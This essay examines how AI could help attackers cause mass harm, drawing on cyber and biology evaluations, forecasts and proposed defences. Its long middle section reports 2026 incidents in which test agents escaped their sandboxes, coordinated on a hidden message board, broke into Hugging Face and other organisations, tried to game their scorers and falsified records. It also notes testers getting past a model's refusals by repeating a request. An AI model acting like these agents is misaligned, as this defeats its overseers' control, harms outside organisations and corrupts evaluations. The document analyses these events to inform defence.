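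A company that judges its own model has mixed motives. Delaying a release loses it money, so it may be tempted to set an easy test or read the results generously. But it can also attract attention and customers if people think its model is dangerously powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes critics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. That would make Mythos Preview less exceptional, but not less capable. AISI's results suggest that both models are good at attacking undefended networks.

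Outside tests like AISI's are therefore more convincing than a company's own announcement. But the testers depend on companies for access to models before release, and their tests cover only the tasks they have had time to build.

### Hosted models and models anyone can download

An AI system can help a lone attacker only if he can use it. Companies run their most capable models on their own computers, where they can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban users. They can tighten these safeguards later if a test shows that a model is more dangerous than they thought.

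In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm from the models, despite the safeguards. The models dated from 2025, and companies have since had time to improve their filters. The laboratory trial used models with the filters switched off, so it measured what they could do for someone who had already got round the filters.

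Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that safeguards were hardly an obstacle in its tests. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

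Open-weight models are only slightly less capable than the leading models. In June 2026 the best one AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, was about as good at short cyber tasks as the leading models of four months earlier. On the simulated networks it matched a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These comparisons cover only cyber tasks, so they are weak evidence of how far open-weight models trail in biology.

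Open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. If the lag had stayed between four and seven months, an open-weight model as capable as the first Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. In July 2026, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that Kimi K3, a newer model intended for open release, was still well behind the best hosted models.

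If an attacker has to wait four months for the open-weight version, organisations that install fixes within weeks have time to protect their networks better. The delay helps less at the many organisations that never fully fix their systems, which will be much as vulnerable as before.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated attack would cost about $85 with the older hosted models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models on that attack, but a person could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with an older hosted model.

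### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Tests measure parts of what an attacker would have to do, so estimating the chance of an actual attack also requires guesses about motives, materials and luck. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with good records as general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

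The next table gives the median expert's answers. The last column shows what each would mean if the risk stayed the same for ten years.

| Scenario | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| LLMs reach certain abilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same abilities, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The second scenario included AI matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. AI was already close to this when the experts answered. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of individual virologists on questions in their own specialities. The safeguards in the third scenario were restrictions on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The experts expected AI to multiply the risk by five, but expected these known precautions to remove most of the increase.

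The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check forecasts of this kind. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of beginners would complete the core tasks without LLMs and 27 per cent with them. The actual figures were 6.6 per cent without and 5.2 per cent with. Virologists' median forecasts were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent, and general forecasters' were the closest, at 8 and 16 per cent.

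After learning the results, most of those who replied again kept or lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They would raise the estimate to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with LLMs and only 5 per cent without. They thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs motive, materials and a suitable virus.

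The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of people with LLMs would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts could be too low, because most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly on written tests than it has. But they have also overestimated how much LLMs help a beginner in a laboratory, and it is hard to tell which mistake matters more for the risk of an epidemic.

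A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. There is no long record of past cases to check these estimates against.

The forecasts also cover more than lone attackers. Parry and colleagues counted attacks by groups and states, and accidental releases from laboratories, as human-caused. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only lone attackers. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. That would mean about 12,000 more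 deaths a year on average, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

A web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Both sets of figures are based on an assumed amount of uplift. In the laboratory trial, the group with LLMs did more than ten points better at growing cells, but no better at completing all three core tasks.

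An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a disaster, but Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is about 12,000 times higher. Most societies could recover from that loss, as they have from worse epidemics. These forecasts are therefore evidence that AI may help someone cause mass death, but much weaker evidence that it will help someone kill so many people that no society could recover.

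### Skill and speed

Nearly all of this evidence concerns skill. Whether others can react in time also depends on speed, which few tests measure.

The laboratory trial is a partial exception. People with LLMs learned to grow cells about six days sooner than people without them. They also submitted their first requests for materials sooner, though they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The trial found no clear difference in speed on the other tasks. Hong and colleagues treated the times as a rough guide to efficiency because participants often worked on several tasks at once.

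This kind of speed gives other people less time to notice an attacker's preparations. Suppose that someone preparing an attack has a 1 per cent chance of being caught each day. Over 180 days, the chance of catching him is about 84 per cent. If AI cut the preparations to 60 days, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. Saving six days out of eight weeks would lower it only slightly, from 43 to about 40 per cent.

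An AI system that carries out each step of a cyberattack faster leaves defenders less time to interrupt the attack, but faster preparation would not speed up an epidemic.

AISI describes an attack's difficulty by how many hours it would take a human expert. An AI could take more or less than 20 hours to carry out an attack rated at 20 hours. AISI measured the models' progress by how much text they had processed, so its results cannot show whether a defender who needed an hour to respond would have been too late. It plans to build networks with active monitoring and people or software responding in real time, where testers could time both the attack and the response.

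## How long it took to notice and stop AI agents in real incidents

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps, without waiting for a person to approve each step. The break-ins provide some of the first real data on how quickly people react to attacks that AI carries out largely by itself. Nobody intended most of these attacks. They happened when AI companies were testing or training their own agents and the agents went beyond their tasks.

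### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off their usual safeguards and tried to keep them off the internet, but they got online and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with safeguards on.

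Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and tried to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

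| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing a shared internal service; the test continues |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
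| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and begins to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face took about two and a half days to end the break-in. The agents ran their first commands on one of its machines on the Saturday afternoon, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator rights on several groups of machines. Hugging Face would have had to respond within that time to prevent this. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. The count includes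 preparations on other organisations' systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to work out what the attacker had done, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked these requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers.

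After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes, any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so slow alerts had probably delayed its response.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI took 12 days to trace what its agents had been doing on the internet since 8 July. It had noticed similar behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in, and an alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff investigated the alert and correctly linked the activity to a hacking test, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to a lawsuit by the state of California, the company thought the activity was part of the test.

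This mistake is easy to understand, because signs of hacking look normal when a company has asked its agents to hack. In terms of the reaction time R, OpenAI detected these signs fairly quickly, on 27 June, but then made the wrong decision, and the agents carried on for another week.

The next alert came when the agents used the internal service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took the service offline, closed some of the gaps the agents had used, and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response.

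OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. While investigating a 19 July alert about a separate intrusion, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

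Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI on its own, since its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. But OpenAI made the connection when it did because its agents had gone on to attack OpenAI itself.

Containment took several more days. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. It found and shut down another version on 29 July.

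### Incidents that came to light later

On 18 June, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites that month.

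On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

AISI reported an incident involving 122 test runs, in which a human maintainer of a software project rejected malicious code. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI described this incident as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

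Of these cases, AISI's is the clearest example of a defence that worked in time. When a project accepts code only after a human maintainer has approved it, an attacker gains little by writing code quickly, because the attack has to wait for that approval. The maintainer still has to recognise the danger, though, and could miss it if agents submitted hundreds of changes a day.

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK points out that the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety and says all large developers face such risks, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site.

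Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that other AI companies, too, often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

Some agents went unnoticed for a long time partly because they disturbed so little. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted in "unexpected ways" with US government websites, including two belonging to the financial regulator and one connected with census data (Ruskin, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites*). OpenAI discovered this by reviewing its agents' past use of the internet. Without such a review, an agent that reads some data and leaves may never be noticed. An agent that wiped a hospital's records would be noticed almost at once, but the records would already be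 gone.

The known delays may also be shorter than those across all incidents, because a break-in that nobody ever notices has no detection time to include.

### Human attackers who used AI

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that deliberately used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and believed that the Chinese state sponsored it. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. They also had to check its results, because it sometimes claimed to have found credentials that did not work.

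Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it identified them. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Disclosed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | 16 July | Agents copied private data, code and credentials |
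| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | To the government on 10 September | Agents gained unauthorised access |
| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Models breached three organisations |
| GTG-1002 | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Attackers breached a few of about 30 targets |

The dates mark different kinds of detection. Hugging Face noticed an attack on itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic noticed what their own models had done to others. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could see the misuse and ban the accounts because Claude ran on computers it controlled. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the targets would have had to notice the attack themselves.

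### Defences, aims or luck

The harm at Hugging Face was probably limited mainly because of what the agents were trying to do. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. An employee who worked on its investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents could have done much more damage. OpenAI's report says they showed that they could modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure, and they downloaded four private collections of its code. They also submitted a change to its source code, but the change never went into use. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) cites more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators on the platform. Someone who wanted to do harm could have tried to delete these users' files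 or hide malicious code in something they would download. Hugging Face might have prevented or reversed this, but the attack did not test whether it could.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the others cheat, even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their tasks. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 per cent took part.

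They also had little to lose by cheating on tasks they expected to fail. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, and two co-authors examined how the test was scored. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, they found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted that it could not solve a task or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason the agents cheated.

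Luck may also have played a part. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified, and the investigators do not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, more than a day before the company cut the agents off. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall partly to this shutdown and partly to the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scoring. Hugging Face's staff therefore faced a weaker attack on Monday than they would have on Saturday.

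Some defences worked. Hugging Face's systems refused one agent's requests for wider access, and its staff eventually removed the agents. OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses in its products would also have helped. In preliminary experiments, a second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The agents were also more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its products.

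These results come from OpenAI's own experiments after the attack, and they concern safeguards that it had switched off for the tests. They suggest that the agents would have been much less dangerous as ordinary products. They give little evidence of what a malicious person could do with an open-weight model, because that person could leave such safeguards out.

The independent evidence is also limited. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to consider only the period up to 13 July, so they did not assess how OpenAI later detected and contained the agents. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a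 full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

Informed people have drawn very different lessons from the attack. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a "major warning shot" that might be the last. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in November that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was close to zero. These are personal judgements, and one incident cannot show which is right. The attack shows that a company can lose control of hundreds of agents for days without knowing it, but it gives little indication of how much harm the agents could have done if they had been trying to.

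### Pauses and penalties

In August, after these incidents, OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training session. Five days later, the company announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. California claims in its lawsuit that this pause lasted only five days and that the work had resumed by 1 October. OpenAI also said in late September that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, citing security problems.

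OpenAI's September pause came sooner after the escape than its response in July, when it stopped all use of the research model 17 days after the agents reached the internet. This suggests that the company had learned something from the first incident. According to Inc. Russia, it had also set up a round-the-clock response system. But a pause doesn't undo harm that has already happened, and companies can't pause models they don't control.

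Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the main US law against computer hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet and led to the student's conviction. A reader replied that intent would be harder to prove against OpenAI, because the company seemed reckless rather than malicious.

California has instead brought a civil case under its consumer protection and public nuisance laws, seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted the 80 cases as 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would pay $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count the violations differently, and the state also wants orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. An identifiable company with money and a reputation to lose is at least easier to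 deter than someone who is anonymous or ready to die.

### If the attacker had meant harm

OpenAI's report warns that criminals will probably use groups of agents like these on purpose. An individual would lack some of the advantages that OpenAI's agents had. Those agents started inside the company's research network, and the tests launched tens of thousands of them. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services just to analyse what had happened. Few people acting alone could pay for an attack on that scale, though they might need fewer agents against a weaker target.

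In other ways, a malicious person would have an advantage. He could tell his agents to destroy things, start on a Friday night and hide their activity from people, which OpenAI's agents made little effort to do. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records, but in the cases they saw, the falsification was aimed at the automatic scorer. The same methods could mislead staff trying to stop an attack.

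A criminal would not ask the victim to cancel stolen credentials either. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know which AI model was involved or who was running it. The organisation responsible contacted Hugging Face four days later. An attacker who kept quiet might have remained unknown for much longer.

Finding the flaws that such an attack relies on has also become cheaper. In October 2026, OpenAI tested a system of AI agents on Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* reports that the agents confirmed 1,724 flaws within 30 hours. They also produced 948 working ways for someone with an ordinary account on a machine to take full control of it. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 for each method.

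The attacker would still need an account on the machine, and the system used a model that OpenAI had not released. The system also writes fixes, so defenders could benefit before attackers have anything similar. But people have to review each fix before it goes to the developers who maintain Linux, and each organisation then has to install it, which often takes weeks.

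## Ways to restore the time to react, and what they cost

Many organisations take weeks to install a software fix. Shortening that delay is one way to keep the damage, D(R), below L, the largest loss a society can absorb. Other proposals would slow the damage, raise L, or reduce the number of people with the means to attack.

| Proposal | What it would change | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
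| Preventive policing | Police detect attackers before they start | Constant surveillance of everyone |
| Limits on AI models and materials | Fewer people have the means | The limits weaken as technology gets cheaper |
| Preparing before a capability spreads | Defenders have time to act | The time may be too short |
| Cleaner air and secure software | Damage grows more slowly | Most places must install them |
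| Automated defence | Deciding and acting take less time | Mistakes happen faster too |
| Resilience | Society can absorb a larger loss | Attacks may keep getting worse |
| Monopoly control | Only one actor has the means | Nobody can restrain that actor |

### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks that secrecy, bans on materials and the threat of punishment would all fail against a weapon as easy to make as his imaginary bomb. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual by changing people's minds would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If 1,000 people are ready to attack, stopping 500 of them prevents devastation only if it would have taken more than 500 attackers to cause it. Nobody knows how many it would take, but if the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000, the chance that it is above 500 is only about 10 per cent.

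This reasoning applies once many people are both willing and able to attack. While attempts are rare and one success would be enough to cause mass harm, halving the number of capable people roughly halves the yearly risk. Partial precautions are therefore most useful early. Bostrom makes a similar exception for the first few years of a new technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories could use it and their employers could screen them.

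For the later stage, Bostrom considers preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. AI software would look for suspicious behaviour and alert an officer, who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its economic output.

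The harm from mistakes could far outweigh the price of the equipment. Suppose one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, or about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that caught 99 per cent of them but accused one innocent person in 1,000 would accuse about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every plotter it caught. It would still miss 80 plotters. Bostrom thinks that after attacks had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even to reach that ratio, the system could accuse no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

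Surveillance gives police more time by letting them react to the preparations instead of the attack. The time gained depends on how long the preparations take and whether they look suspicious. Growing bacteria for a weapon, for example, may look much like growing them for a vaccine.

The system would also take many years to build, but Bostrom warns that the world might have only hours or days to react after somebody published an easy method of mass destruction. He therefore suggests that governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a ready-made tool for any government that wanted to oppress its people. But he adds that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic.

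Every country would have to take part. If one release of a disease could kill billions, a single state that refused to police its citizens would endanger all the others, so Bostrom thinks the world would need an institution strong enough to force that state to comply. The same institution could remove the danger of a nuclear first strike launched without fear of retaliation, by ordering states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and sending inspectors to check. States may never agree to create such an institution. The Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war threatened them both, and disarmament could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars, yet after decades of effort they had disarmed only to a limited extent.

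Bostrom doesn't reach an overall verdict on whether these measures would be worth their dangers. Schneier feared that frightened societies would accept a police state and that somebody would still destroy those societies. Anyone running a global system has to worry about the least controlled person in the least controlled country.

### Keeping capable AI out of reach

Governments and companies could instead try to keep dangerous AI away from people who might misuse it. Governments can track advanced chips, and developers can guard their models against theft and train them to refuse dangerous requests. Developers also decide whether to release a model, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that such decisions can change global security faster than states can write rules. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody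 can enforce safeguards on a capable model that runs on someone else's hardware.

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but doubts that governments can restrict access for more than a couple of years. Building the most advanced system of the day takes enormous computing power, so governments can find the few organisations able to do it. But the cost of matching any particular ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. A cost of $100 million that fell tenfold each year would be $10,000 after four years. Toner observes that a task that needs one of the world's best computing centres can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

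She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who gets a dangerous design from an AI system still needs physical material to make it. Laboratories often buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which can screen the orders. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

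Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice in the United States. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued its first guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a presidential order in 2025 left the requirement in doubt. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter calling for a law requiring screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

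A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, using software that a government agency has tested. They must also verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The benchtop machines must not run any job that approved software has not cleared. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

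Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. This gap is serious because a lone attacker is unlikely to depend on a federal grant. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report, also describes weaknesses that specialists found in the policy. Esvelt welcomed the policy but warned that someone could divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them recognised it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories, and that people can modify organisms without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called compulsory checks real progress, but doubted that the agency responsible would get enough money to carry them out quickly.

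American rules also cover only part of the market. ChinaTalk reports that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so customers could send their orders to a country with looser rules. However, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might adopt American standards, even without a treaty, to keep selling in the large American market.

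The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought compulsory screening and limits on AI models would together remove most of the extra epidemic risk from AI. Screening that private buyers can avoid would presumably remove less.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Toner wants governments to use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the delay before a dangerous AI capability becomes widely available. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security in that time, and developers could build the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar. Health agencies could stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner offers these as examples, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

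Defenders can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous models or by predicting sooner what future models will be able to do. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help beginners make known pathogens.

The buffer may still be too short. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. That is long enough for a well-run company to install many software fixes, but governments move more slowly. The new American policy on DNA screening will not be fully in force until 29 months after the May 2025 order to replace the old rules. Governments therefore have to start before the first dangerous model appears, which means relying on forecasts of what AI will let people do, and such forecasts have sometimes been badly wrong.

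Toner acknowledges that very fast progress in AI could defeat her plan. Someone might also find a way to make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave defenders hardly any warning. One reader asked why countries should not slow AI development instead, to give people longer to adapt. The reader also thought total surveillance might eventually become necessary, in which case it would be better to plan it when there is no emergency.

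*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* objects that preparation costs much more than attack. For example, releasing two diseases at once might be much cheaper than preparing for several pandemics. This is a reasonable worry about vaccines, which usually protect against one disease each. But some defences work against many diseases, so their cost does not have to rise with the number of threats.

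### Slowing the damage without knowing the attacker

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes defences of this kind. He is responding to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI infects almost everybody with biological weapons that spread quietly, then triggers them all at once. He objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary new technology while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

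To slow a disease, he would filter and ventilate indoor air and treat it with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that disables microbes. Sensors would detect unfamiliar viruses, and rapid tests would tell people within hours that they were infected. He also hopes for ways to strengthen the immune system against many diseases. His rough guess is that better air would cut transmission fourfold, early warning threefold and stronger immunity by half as much again. Together that makes

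4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

so each infected person would pass the disease to one-eighteenth as many others. An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. The next table applies his figures to a virus whose carriers would otherwise infect three people each and to one about as contagious as measles, with 15.

| Defences | New cases per case, starting from 3 | New cases per case, starting from 15 |
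|---|---|---|
| All three measures everywhere | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All three, but clean air in only half the places where infection happens | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Clean air in half of those places and nothing else | 1.9 | 9.4 |

The full programme would stop even the measles-like virus, but leaving half the air untreated would let it spread again. The programme would require installing and maintaining equipment in a great many homes, schools and buses. Buterin accepts that some of his measures may be unrealistic on a short timetable.

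Clean air works before anyone knows an attack has begun, so it is valuable against a stealth pandemic. The threefold gain from early warning is less certain, because it requires a test that recognises the new disease. Air filters cannot stop an infection that spreads through sex or insect bites. Buterin also says his biological arguments do not cover tiny killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules).

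He expects software to eventually favour defence even more strongly. If developers had AI that could find every flaw in a program, or prove that it had none, they could repair it before release. They would still make mistakes about what people wanted a program to do, and would probably tolerate flaws in unimportant features. But he thinks they could make the systems that keep people alive very secure. His evidence for the trend is thin, and part of it is a graph of declining error rates based on a survey by an AI research tool. His conclusion also depends on defenders having time to replace old software.

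Buterin's proposed defences work only if the attacker does not control everyone's physical security, cannot disable all their defences by hacking, and does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. A superintelligent AI might break these conditions, but a lone person with today's tools almost certainly could not. His plan is therefore more convincing against individuals than against the superintelligent AI he had in mind, provided that people install the defences in time.

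Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". A filter protects people without anyone having to watch them or work out who is dangerous. It can also deter an attacker who fears failure. Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail would strongly deter an AI that already held a powerful position. It would do less to deter someone who only wanted to kill as many people as possible.

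### Letting machines respond

When an attack gets past defences, people may be too slow to stop it, as they were with the Slammer worm. Software could disconnect an infected computer within seconds, without waiting for an administrator. This might also have limited the Hugging Face break-in, which spread over a weekend, if the software had chosen the right machines to disconnect.

It can also choose wrongly, or fail in some simpler way. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, over a hundred times as many as Slammer infected. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment, even though there had been no attack.

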